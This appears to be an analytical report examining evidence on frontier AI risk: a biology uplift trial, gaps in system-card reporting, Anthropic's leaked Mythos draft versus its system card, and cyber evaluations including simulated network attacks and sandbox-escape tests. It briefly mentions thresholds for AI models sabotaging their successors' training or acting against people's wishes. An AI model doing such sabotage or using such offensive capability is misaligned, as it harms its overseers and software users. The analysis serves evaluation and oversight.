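These measures resemble Anthropic's stated plan for a CB-2 model, which is to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses. For models past CB-2, Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop even well-funded attackers from stealing them, but it does not promise to meet that standard on its own. It admitted in June that a determined and highly capable state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities, for example by stealing the model, though it did not think such states were making this a priority. Declaring the model CB-2 would have drawn attention to that weakness, so Anthropic had a motive not to, whether or not it acted on that motive, and it alone made the decision. Anthropic planned to say more in a forthcoming risk report, but GovAI points out that those reports also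 rely largely on self-reporting.

Anthropic's overall estimates of risk also rose. For known weapons, it called the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible" in April and "low but still not negligible" in June. It did not explain the change, though one obvious difference is that anyone can use Fable 5, while Mythos Preview went only to selected partners. For novel weapons, it called the risk low both times, but in June it added that the risk was higher than for any previous model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, again describes a general version that will not perform certain biological tasks and a second version with fewer restrictions.

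### A trial in a physical laboratory

Almost all of this evidence comes from written work, and the developers organised nearly all of it. Hong and colleagues instead tested 153 novices in a physical laboratory, randomly assigning them to work with either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026). Because the assignment was random, any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce is due to the AI.

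The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks. In the AI group 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The groups were almost equal in size, so these figures represent about four and five people, and the difference is not statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of the individual tasks and estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI making success about a quarter less likely to AI making it more than two and a half times as likely. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it is more useful for suggesting what to test next than for settling the question.

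Still, the trial makes a very large effect unlikely. If AI had made novices five times as likely to complete the sequence, about a third of the AI group, or some 25 people, should have completed it. But the trial could easily have missed smaller effects. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, only about a quarter of the time.

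Smaller effects could still matter because they can compound over several steps. If a project requires three tasks in a row, and AI makes success at each one 1.4 times as likely, the chance of completing all three rises by a factor of about 2.7 (1.4³), assuming that success at one task doesn't affect the next. The completion rates show no sign of such an effect, but there were only nine completions in total, so an effect would be unlikely to show up.

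The trial therefore neither confirms nor refutes the developers' warnings. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI claimed only that they could not rule out their models giving serious help to novices, and a study with so few completions can't rule it out either. The participants were novices, so the result is relevant to CB-1 and to OpenAI's High level. It doesn't show what Mythos 5 could do for a well-funded team of biologists, which is Anthropic's main worry about that model. The models in the trial were also about a year older than Mythos 5.

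The trial is better evidence against treating test scores as a measure of danger. OpenAI's April 2025 model, o3, scored 44% on a set of virology questions about practical laboratory problems, while human experts averaged about 22%. Yet novices who used models from the same period completed the trial's laboratory sequence no more often than novices who did not. An assessor who had seen only the scores would probably have expected a much bigger gap between the groups.

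As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with a 2026 model. Anthropic has said it is supporting longer studies of how much hands-on skill matters. Such studies are slow compared with the pace of new models. Hong and colleagues published their results in the same month that Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview. A government that waits for laboratory evidence about a model will probably get it after that model's successor is on sale.

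### Missing details in published reports

Until such trials exist, outsiders must rely mostly on the biology sections of system cards. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared these sections in the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, with STREAM, a checklist they had helped to write. STREAM lists what an outside expert needs to know to interpret a test, such as how many questions it had and how well humans did.

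Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met in part or in full by at least one report, but no single report met that many on any one test. At best, o3's report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test, Claude 4's met 11 of 23, and Gemini's met 5 of 19. Companies could therefore improve their reports a good deal just by copying one another's practices.

Some of the omissions changed what the results seemed to mean. Google compared Gemini only with its own earlier models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and roughly level on the others. OpenAI ran the virology questions in an easier form, with one correct answer each, and o3 tied with its predecessor, o1, at 59%. The test's makers recommended a harder form, though they published that advice only after OpenAI's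 report. In that form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that OpenAI's report didn't show.

None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. One of these was providing an example question, which matters most when a test is private. For instance, Anthropic tested Opus 4 on 33 questions about biological weapons, and outsiders cannot tell whether they required careful reasoning or just recall. Another was giving a full account of elicitation. Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold some of these details, because they could help attackers. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies remove the sensitive parts of an example, and let an independent party see the full details and vouch for them publicly.

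The most serious omission was that no company stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. This makes a borderline decision like the one on Mythos 5 very hard to challenge. Anthropic's 2026 cards give cut-offs for its automated tests, and human scores for some of them. In April it also gave a cut-off for its expert panel, which was a rating of 4 from a third of the experts. The June card has no cut-off for the panel, although Anthropic relied heavily on expert opinion in a much closer case. Anthropic also doesn't say there what combination of results would have put Mythos 5 past CB-2.

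The comparison covers only three reports, and only question-and-answer tests, not red teaming or uplift trials. Reed and colleagues thought reporting had become more detailed over time, and they chose companies that were already among the most open. A newer review from the Norwegian research centre Simula, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, covers the whole June card, not biology in particular. It concluded that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because those results depend on Anthropic's internal tools and large computing budgets. The reviewers found similar problems at OpenAI and Google.

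## Claude Mythos: the leaked draft compared with the system card

Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft announcement of Claude Mythos in March 2026 and published a system card of more than 200 pages twelve days later. Outsiders usually see only a developer's final, edited claims, but here they can compare what the company had planned to announce with what it was willing to publish alongside its test results.

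### The leak

Anthropic kept its website files in a central store where uploads were public unless someone changed the setting. On 26 March, the magazine Fortune told the company that people with some technical knowledge could search it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported that the store held close to 3,000 files that had never appeared on Anthropic's site. The count came from Alexandre Pauwels, a Cambridge security researcher who examined the store for Fortune. Many of the files were leftover images, but one was a draft blog post announcing a new model. Anthropic blamed human error, closed the store and called the material "early drafts of content considered for publication".

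The blog post may have been a later draft than that suggests. It had headings and a publication date, which Nolan took as a sign of a planned launch. But it used two names, Mythos and Capybara, for what seemed to be the same model, so Anthropic had probably not settled the text. Neither detail shows whether the company's testers had checked it. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of the model on 24 February, so whoever wrote the draft had at most a month of wide internal use to draw on.

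### Anthropic's words and Fortune's

The main news story, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), quoted parts of the draft and paraphrased others. Its most alarming phrase is a paraphrase: Nolan wrote that Anthropic believed the model posed "unprecedented cybersecurity risks". The word "unprecedented" is not in any sentence she quoted from the draft, and later in the story she called the same risks "significant". She also paraphrased the statements that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release.

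Anthropic itself described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities." The sentences Nolan quoted about risk are more tentative. In them, Anthropic said it wanted to understand the model's "potential near-term risks" in cybersecurity, beyond what its own tests could show, and to share the results with defenders.

The draft's strongest warning was about later models. Anthropic wrote that Mythos "presages an upcoming wave of models" able to exploit weaknesses in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders". Nolan explained this as a concern that hackers could use Mythos itself for large-scale attacks. Anthropic may well have had that concern, but its sentence was a forecast about a group of models, which needs different evidence from a claim about an existing model.

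An Anthropic spokesperson described the model to Fortune much more calmly, saying that it had "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity" and that Anthropic was testing it with a few early customers, "as is standard practice across the industry". The spokesperson called it a "step change" but mentioned no danger beyond saying the company was being deliberate about the release. So outsiders had two accounts of the same ability from the same company on the same day, and neither included a test result.

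### The three accounts side by side

| | Draft, leaked 26 March | Spokesperson, 26 March | System card, 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" | "a step change and the most capable we've built to date" | Anthropic's most capable model, with "a striking leap in scores" |
| Cyber ability | "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 | "meaningful advances" | "a step-change in vulnerability discovery and exploitation" |
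| Lead over rivals | "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" | No claim | No general claim in cyber; outside testers report that it finished a simulated attack no other frontier model had |
| Risk | "potential near-term risks" in cybersecurity; "unprecedented" in Nolan's paraphrase | No mention | Wide release could speed up attacks; catastrophic risks "remain low" |
| Release plan | Early access for organisations, to strengthen their code; in Nolan's paraphrase, costly to run and not ready for general release | A small group of early customers | No general release; selected partners may use it for cyber defence |

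Anthropic kept the claim of a large general improvement, and the card contains the scores needed to check it. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software, Mythos Preview scored 77.8% and Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, scored 53.4%. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad the scores were 97.6% and 42.3%. "Dramatically higher" fairly describes those results, but not the results on tests where Opus 4.6 was already near the maximum score, such as the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where the score rose from 91.3% to 94.5%.

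The phrase "step change" is harder to check. Anthropic tried to measure it by combining results from hundreds of tests, most of them internal, into one score per model and comparing the recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. By this measure, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the company divided the two periods. The calculation uses only a few models, and few of the tests are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well. Progress probably did speed up, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

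The system card does not repeat the leaked draft's claim that the model was far ahead of every other model in cyber. It compares Mythos Preview's cyber results only with those of earlier Claude models. On general tests, it does compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, using scores published by those companies and public leaderboards. The gap varied widely, with Mythos Preview leading GPT-5.4 by 20 points on SWE-bench Pro and Gemini by 0.2 on GPQA Diamond. If Anthropic believed it was far ahead in hacking, it had a reason to show this, though it may have lacked comparable scores from its rivals. The card's only evidence for the claim is the outside testers' report that no other frontier model had finished one of their simulated attacks.

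Anthropic also left the forecast about defenders out of the card's cyber section. It added the more specific claim that the model can, with little human help, find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. This claim is more useful to outsiders than "far ahead" because someone can confirm that a particular flaw exists and that an attack using it works. Anthropic put most of its evidence for the claim in a separate technical post.

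The published release plan is stricter and more precise than the one in the leaked draft. Defenders get access first under both, but in the published plan, called Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partners are organisations that maintain important software, and they may use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitors their use for signs of attack but does not block requests, since defenders often need to do the same things as attackers. For later models that it sells to everyone, Anthropic plans to block clearly malicious requests, as well as most of the riskier requests that have legitimate uses.

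A day after publishing the card, Anthropic listed several changes to it, including the removal of a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from Opus 4.6. The error was minor, but readers could see that the company had fixed it. Outsiders can't tell what Anthropic corrected between the leaked draft and the card, or why.

### Low catastrophic risk and a withheld model

In the system card, Anthropic said it had decided not to release the model generally, largely because of its hacking abilities, yet concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low". It added in a footnote that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

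This is because the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which was in force when the card came out, don't cover hacking. The policy has four thresholds. The first two, CB-1 and CB-2, cover known and novel chemical and biological weapons, respectively. The third applies to AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage something important, such as the training of their own successors. The fourth applies to models that could automate research, especially AI research.

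Anthropic based its conclusion about catastrophic risk on these four. It estimated that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. It called the risk that its models would themselves act against people's wishes very low, though higher than for earlier models. It also judged that Mythos Preview could not yet speed up AI research enough to pass the fourth threshold. The card has a long section on cyber, but Anthropic did not give a risk level there.

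The policy also defines "catastrophic" narrowly, as the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". In a separate legal compliance document, Anthropic counts as catastrophic anything that could kill more than 50 people in one incident or cause a billion dollars in damage. A successful attack on a large bank or a group of hospitals could easily meet the legal definition but fall far short of the policy's.

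Anthropic wrote the separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It describes the framework as having tiers for judging capabilities in each category of risk, including cyber offence, but the card's cyber section does not place Mythos Preview in a tier. OpenAI's policy has High and Critical thresholds for cyber, so an outsider could at least ask whether an OpenAI model had reached either, but there was no equivalent answer for Mythos Preview.

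The two statements are therefore consistent, but a reader who skipped the definitions could easily conclude that Anthropic considered the model fairly safe in every respect. The sentence about catastrophic risk provides almost no information about the risk of cyberattacks.

The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos* that the policy's failure to pick up the cyber risk "should be alarming", and that Anthropic had left cyber out when it already knew about the model. The timing partly supports this. The third version of the policy took effect on 24 February, the day Anthropic's staff gained access to Mythos Preview. According to the card, the company then had signs that the model would be very capable in general, and it may have found out about the hacking abilities only in later testing. That explanation can't apply to Version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, after the leak of the draft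 in which Anthropic's staff had described the model as far ahead of all others in cyber.

Anthropic revised its policy in late April and again in May, and its log of the changes lists no cyber threshold in either revision. The company could reply that, as the policy's introduction explains, the policy is only for the most extreme harms and Anthropic handles others elsewhere. That reply is less convincing because the company did not continue to treat hacking as a lesser risk. In a proposal for legislation that June, Anthropic (2026) named offensive cyber operations as one of four catastrophic risks that the largest developers should have to test for.

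### Withholding the model as evidence

No rule required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, so the decision is a costly signal. The company gave up sales that its own policy would have allowed. In Version 3.1 of that policy, it had just made explicit that it may withhold a model in cases the policy does not cover, which it described as clarifying a freedom it already had.

The leaked draft is more informative than the card about running costs, which may also have contributed to the decision to withhold Mythos Preview. The model was expensive to run, if Nolan's paraphrase of the draft is accurate. In the card, the company explains the decision without mentioning cost, but it attributes the decision only "largely" to the model's cyber abilities, so it may have had other reasons. Withholding the model is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it would be if the model were cheap to run and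 ready for sale.

Nine weeks after the system card, Anthropic released Fable 5, a newer model with extra safeguards, for general use. This fits its stated plan to develop safeguards first, but it also means the company gave up at most a few months of sales.

A voluntary decision is also easier to reverse than one that a policy requires. Anthropic did not publish a test that Mythos Preview would have to pass, or a condition that the world's software would have to meet, before general release. The same thezvi review concluded that the outcome depends on whether the company can be trusted, because a rule is unnecessary for a company that acts sensibly and won't protect anyone from one that doesn't. That is too pessimistic about rules. A written threshold can't force a company to behave well, but it lets employees, journalists and regulators identify when the company has broken its word.

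### What the cyber results cover

The system card is a much better source than the leaked draft on what Anthropic tested. Anthropic also discloses in the card that several of its tests were too easy, or easier than a real attack.

Cybench is a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Anthropic used 35 of them because of limits in its computing setup, and Mythos Preview solved every one in all ten attempts. A perfect score means the test is too easy to measure the model's full ability, and a much weaker model might have scored nearly as well. Anthropic considers Cybench no longer informative enough for the best models.

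CyberGym leaves more room for improvement. In each of its 1,507 tasks, the model gets a general description of a known weakness in real open-source software and has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 with one attempt per task, compared with 0.67 for Opus 4.6, which means it succeeded on about 240 more tasks and failed on roughly half as many. But knowing roughly what kind of weakness to look for makes the task considerably easier, so the result is stronger evidence that the model can reproduce known weaknesses than that it can discover new ones.

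The third test used Firefox 147, an old version of the web browser. Opus 4.6 had earlier helped Mozilla, Firefox's maker, find flaws in that version but had turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and let it try five times with each, for a total of 250 attempts. The company reports that the model could "very reliably" pick out the most useful flaws and build attacks from them.

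Two details in the card make this result less impressive. First, Anthropic tested the part of the browser that runs the code in web pages without the process sandbox, which is meant to keep a hijacked page away from the rest of the computer, and without other layers of protection. An attacker would still have to get past these defences in a real browser. Second, almost every success used the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes the model started from. The 250 attempts therefore provide much less independent evidence than a reader might expect from their number. They mostly show that the model could repeatedly recognise and exploit those two flaws.

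Anthropic noticed this and repeated the test without the two flaws. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both tests, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably. This is a real improvement, but probably a smaller one than a reader would infer from the success rates alone. Mozilla had fixed the flaws by the next version, Firefox 148.

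Outside testers, whom Anthropic does not name in this part of the card, tried an early version of Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an attacker has to break into step by step. It was the first model to complete one of their private ranges. It also completed an attack on a simulated company network, which no other frontier model had done. The testers estimated that this attack would take an expert more than ten hours. The ranges contained common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords.

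The testers concluded that the model could attack "at least small-scale enterprise networks with weak security posture" on its own. Their examples of weak security were a lack of active defences, little monitoring and slow responses. A small firm without a security team can see that this description fits its network, though a large bank that monitors its network around the clock can't tell from the result how well it would hold up. The testers' conclusion is narrower than "far ahead of any other AI model" and much more useful in a threat assessment.

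The model could not complete the testers' range that simulated operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places like factories and power plants. It also found no new way out of a properly configured, fully updated sandbox. But the testers limited how much text the model could process, and its results were still improving when it reached the limit, so an attacker who let it process more might do better.

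Anthropic's own cyber tests may also understate the model's abilities. The company ran them with extended reasoning switched off and at the default effort level, although it gave the model a separate tool for thinking between steps. It used maximum effort for most of its general tests and doesn't explain the difference. The targets were easier than real ones, which raises the cyber results, but the settings were probably weaker than a determined attacker would choose, which lowers them. An assessor can't tell from the results which effect is larger.

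These details are easy to miss. In a long review of the card, thezvi skipped the cyber section, postponed the subject to a later post and wrote that the evaluations "can be approximated with 'yes.'" The blogger openly took Anthropic's word and gave sensible reasons, including that large technology companies had agreed to take part and that a false claim would quickly backfire. Those reasons support the claim that the model is good at hacking, but they are little evidence of which defences it can beat, which was the subject of the skipped section.

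### Judgement in place of tests

Besides Cybench, Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations", Anthropic writes. This means that the model scores too high for these tests to show the limit of its ability. The company therefore has to rely more on trends, which are noisy, and on its staff's impressions, which it calls "inherently subjective".

Anthropic's decision about automated research is the clearest example. The company used to give its models a set of research tasks, and a model that failed them was clearly below the threshold. Mythos Preview does too well on these tasks to be ruled out this way. Anthropic says it placed the model below the threshold mainly because staff had used it extensively and it did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's scaling policy, made this judgement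 after talking with employees and watching their work.

Anthropic supported its conclusion with a survey of 18 staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the software around it. The company suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the staff, as had happened with the previous model, but this time it did not hold those discussions. Anthropic may be right, but it assumed that a check it had skipped would have supported its conclusion, and in such a small survey two or three changed answers would make a large difference.

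The company also had evidence that it would not publish. It attributes the recent jump in capability to advances by human researchers rather than to help from earlier models, based on interviews with the people involved. It calls this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it is "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal its research. Some external reviewers received more information.

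Anthropic is unusually frank about these weaknesses. It held its conclusion on research with "less confidence than for any prior model", and it admitted finding oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate its models' capabilities. These admissions do not make its conclusions more certain. Outsiders can check a conclusion that depends on a test by asking for the questions and repeating it, but they cannot repeat an officer's conversations with colleagues.

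### Early claims that shrank

The card also provides rare evidence of how excitement inside a company compares with what the company finds when it checks. In the first weeks of internal use, some people at Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The company followed up each claim and found that the contribution seemed real, but "smaller or differently shaped than initially understood".

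In some cases, staff had mistaken the model's reliable execution of an approach specified by a person for an independent discovery. In others, it became less clear who deserved the credit once Anthropic had reconstructed the sequence of events. The mistakes were therefore mainly about how much the model had done without people, which outsiders also could not establish about Claude's role in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

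In a staff survey, technical employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without any AI, although their answers varied widely. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the company's overall rate of progress, partly because testing new ideas also takes computing power. It estimated that doubling the rate would take a productivity gain about ten times as large. The employees may be right about their own tasks, but someone who heard only the fourfold figure could greatly overestimate the effect on the company's research.

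The follow-up has weaknesses as evidence. Anthropic says only that there were "several" claims and does not describe them. It acknowledges that it looked only at claims of success. If you check only the most impressive reports, most of them will look worse afterwards, even if people on average judge the model correctly. Nobody looked for contributions that staff had overlooked. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because major discoveries by the model alone would have made it harder to argue that the model was below the threshold for automated research.

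The claims were also about research, where it can take weeks to find out whether an idea matters. Hacking claims are often easier to check, because an attack either works or fails. Early enthusiasm is therefore more likely to mislead people about how difficult the target was or how much help the model had than about whether the model broke in.

The leaked draft comes from the same period, and "far ahead" is the sort of claim about the size of an improvement that staff were getting wrong at the time. The claim may still have been true. But outsiders who read the draft in March had good reason to believe that Mythos was a considerable improvement, and much less reason to trust Anthropic's claim about how far ahead it was.

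## Claude Mythos: what outsiders could check, and what they found

Anthropic's security researchers published a technical post about Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the same day as the system card. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, serious flaws that attackers could use to break into software or disable it. They could describe only a few, because more than 99% still had no fix and publishing them would have given attackers a list of targets. Anthropic had a good reason for secrecy, but it meant that almost nobody outside the company could check its most important claim when it was new. Software maintainers, a government institute, academics and Anthropic itself have since provided more evidence.

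### The flaws Anthropic described

Carlini and colleagues named three flaws in widely used free software. A 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD lets an attacker crash machines remotely. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a similar system, gives an attacker full control of some servers that run it. The third flaw, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video. Anthropic says the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit, so of the three, only the FreeBSD flaw shows that the model found a way to take over a machine.

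The maintainers of all three programs fixed the flaws, which is good evidence that they were real. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) matched each flaw to a public fix or advisory. But a fix doesn't show who found the flaw or how much help they had.

In the FreeBSD case, it was unclear even which model had been used. FreeBSD's advisory of 26 March credits an Anthropic researcher, Nicholas Carlini, "using Claude", without saying which Claude. Davi Ottenheimer, a blogger and critic of Anthropic, argued in flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026) that the discovery came before Mythos. He later added a correction because Carlini wrote to him confirming that the model was Mythos Preview. The confirmation is probably true, since a named researcher would damage his reputation by lying, but it still comes from Anthropic.

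Carlini and colleagues also reported that, in several thousand scans of Linux, the model found flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but the system's layered defences stopped it from turning any of them into a working attack. Its only working attacks on Linux required the attacker to already have an ordinary account on the machine. Those attacks are still serious, but an intruder would first need another way in.

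### What a hash proves

Anthropic published hashes for some of the flaws it was keeping secret. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. The same document always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can practically work out the text from its hash, or write a different document with the same hash.

Anthropic's post contains 15 hashes of reports and working attacks that involve browsers, operating systems, a smartphone and other software. When the company releases one of these documents, anyone can recalculate its hash and compare it with the published one. A match proves that Anthropic had that exact document when it published the hash.

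A matching hash doesn't show that the document contains anything useful. Carlini and colleagues point out in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Once a document is public, other researchers can test whether the flaw is real and the attack works, but they still can't tell from the hash whether the model or a person wrote it. Until then, the hash is slightly better evidence than an ordinary statement, because it commits the company to publishing the document, and a company with nothing to show would be exposed when the document was due.

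Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. For flaws reported by 7 April, the latest possible deadline was 20 August. The post gives no reporting dates, so outsiders cannot work out the deadline for each document.

On 17 July the post still listed all 15 hashes. Anthropic was within its time limit, which had not yet passed for any flaw reported after 4 March. But one hash was for a report on a flaw in a cryptography library that had become public on the morning of 7 April, so secrecy was no longer an obvious reason to withhold that report. It is unclear whether Anthropic opened the hashes by 20 August. On its launch page for Project Glasswing, Anthropic had made a looser promise to reveal the details "after a fix is in place", which could let a flaw that nobody fixes stay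 secret indefinitely.

Anthropic has since built a much larger public ledger, which held 7,349 hashes by 2 November. One of the flaws it has revealed there is in Firecracker, a program that runs virtual machines. This flaw resembles an unnamed one in the April post, but Anthropic does not link it to any of the original 15 hashes. The ledger also uses a longer type of hash, so nobody can match the two sets by comparing them.

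According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash from the ledger and marks any finding it withdraws, so it cannot quietly drop its mistakes. This is a clear advantage over the April list. But the date beside each hash comes from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day the company calculated or listed it, so an outsider who wants proof of the date needs a saved copy of the page. The documents behind the hashes also have no field for the model, so even an opened one does not show that Mythos Preview found the flaw.

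### From 198 reports to thousands of flaws

The model rated the severity of the flaws it found. To check the ratings, Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 reports. They gave the same rating in 89% of them and a rating within one level in 98%. Anthropic wrote that if this held for the rest, the remaining findings would include more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high severity. Tom's Hardware called the announcement a sales pitch and objected that the claim of thousands of flaws relied on just 198 reviews.

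If Anthropic had chosen the 198 reports at random, they would have been enough to estimate the rate among thousands of others. The standard error of the 89% figure would be √(0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 198), or about 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 85% to 93%.

Anthropic sends the findings that look most severe to human reviewers first, so the reviewed reports are not a random sample. The interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling and does not apply to reports that had little chance of being selected.

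Choosing the most severe reports for review could make the model look either worse or better than it is. It tends to select reports that overstate a flaw. Suppose the model examines 1,000 medium flaws and 50 critical ones, rates every critical flaw correctly, and wrongly calls 5% of the medium ones critical. It is right about 95% of the time, but half of its 100 "critical" ratings are wrong. Reviewers who saw only those 100 would think the model much worse than it is. But a flaw that causes a dramatic failure is easy to recognise, so the model may do worse on the subtler flaws that reviewers have not reached.

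By November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) compared Claude's ratings with those of outside security firms for 1,868 reports, a much larger sample than in April. Overall, the ratings matched exactly for 88.0% of reports and were within one level for 97.9%, almost the same as in April, but the agreement was very uneven.

| Claude's rating | Reports | Firm gave the same rating | Share |
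|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 | 56% |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 | 96% |
| Medium | 404 | 367 | 91% |
| Low | 34 | 27 | 79% |

The firms lowered 110 of Claude's 302 critical ratings to high and another 22 to medium or low. Overall agreement looks good because most of the reports were in the high category, where Claude and the firms nearly always agreed. Anthropic explains that the firms consider each project's rules for rating severity, which Claude does not see. This explanation is fair, but it also gives outsiders a reason to prefer the firms' ratings.

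The difference matters for the April forecast. If the model had rated 1,200 flaws critical, an 89% agreement rate would leave about 1,070 critical, and a 56% rate would leave about 675. Most of the others would still be serious, since the firms put 1,373 of Claude's 1,430 ratings (96%) at either critical or high.

Anthropic's statement that nearly all of these flaws were severe has therefore held up well, but its estimate of how many were critical was probably too high. Neither conclusion is certain, because the new sample isn't random either. It covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and it includes findings from other Claude models.

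### Confirmed flaws and fixed flaws

The same dashboard has the best count of how many findings were confirmed, reported and fixed. By 2 November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 629.

Ottenheimer argued that press coverage of an earlier version of these numbers confused tens of thousands of candidates with the much smaller number that anyone had checked. In the spring, people had checked about 1,750 candidates and confirmed 1,587, of which 1,094 were of high or critical severity. He was right about the difference, and about five in six candidates still have no outside review. But the firms have now reviewed more than three times as many as had been checked in the spring, and the share they confirm has risen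 slightly, so it's hard to argue that most of the findings are false.

The count of "confirmed" flaws includes some that someone else had already reported and some that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for unchecked findings. In November it lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of one another. The thousands it claimed in April may have included duplicates too.

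Anthropic pays the firms and compiles the figures, so the maintainers are a more independent check. They had responded to 3,635 reports by November. Public catalogues now have entries for flaws found through this programme in Linux, OpenSSL, PostgreSQL, LibreOffice and many other projects. Each entry gives outsiders a specific flaw to examine, which they almost never had in April.

Maintainers have fixed only about 12% of the reported flaws, though that is more than the 97 fixes Anthropic had counted by late May. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) argues that AI has made flaws much easier to find but not much easier to fix, which is a more convincing explanation for the low number than that the reports weren't worth much. Writing the new code is often the easy part, and maintainers also have to make sure the change breaks nothing else, adapt it to older versions and schedule a release.

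Sistany also argues that the unfixed flaws differ from the fixed ones because teams fix the easiest flaws first. The harder ones often involve a program's basic design, which can make them more useful to an attacker. He admits that there are exceptions and presents this as an argument rather than a measurement. If he is right, the fewer than 1% of flaws that had fixes in April were a poor guide to the rest. Anthropic similarly wrote that the attacks it could discuss were the simplest ones.

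A published fix protects only the people who install it. In 2025, organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on a list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon figures cited by Sistany. How much a long list of confirmed flaws helps defenders therefore depends on how quickly they can work through it.

The evidence that Claude models found hundreds of real flaws is now about as good as it could be, and they very likely found thousands. The dashboard does not separate the models' findings, so there is no way to tell how many of these flaws Mythos Preview had found by 7 April.

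### UK AISI's simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often before release, ran its own tests on Mythos Preview. The results are the best independent evidence of what the model can do by itself.

Some of these tests are puzzles in which the model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could solve any of the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. UK AISI described this only as continued improvement. It was more impressed by how the model did in a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared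 with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

In May, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished a second simulated attack, on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that simulation before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the company attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

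With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as 3 against 6 more than a third of the time. The success on the second simulation is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

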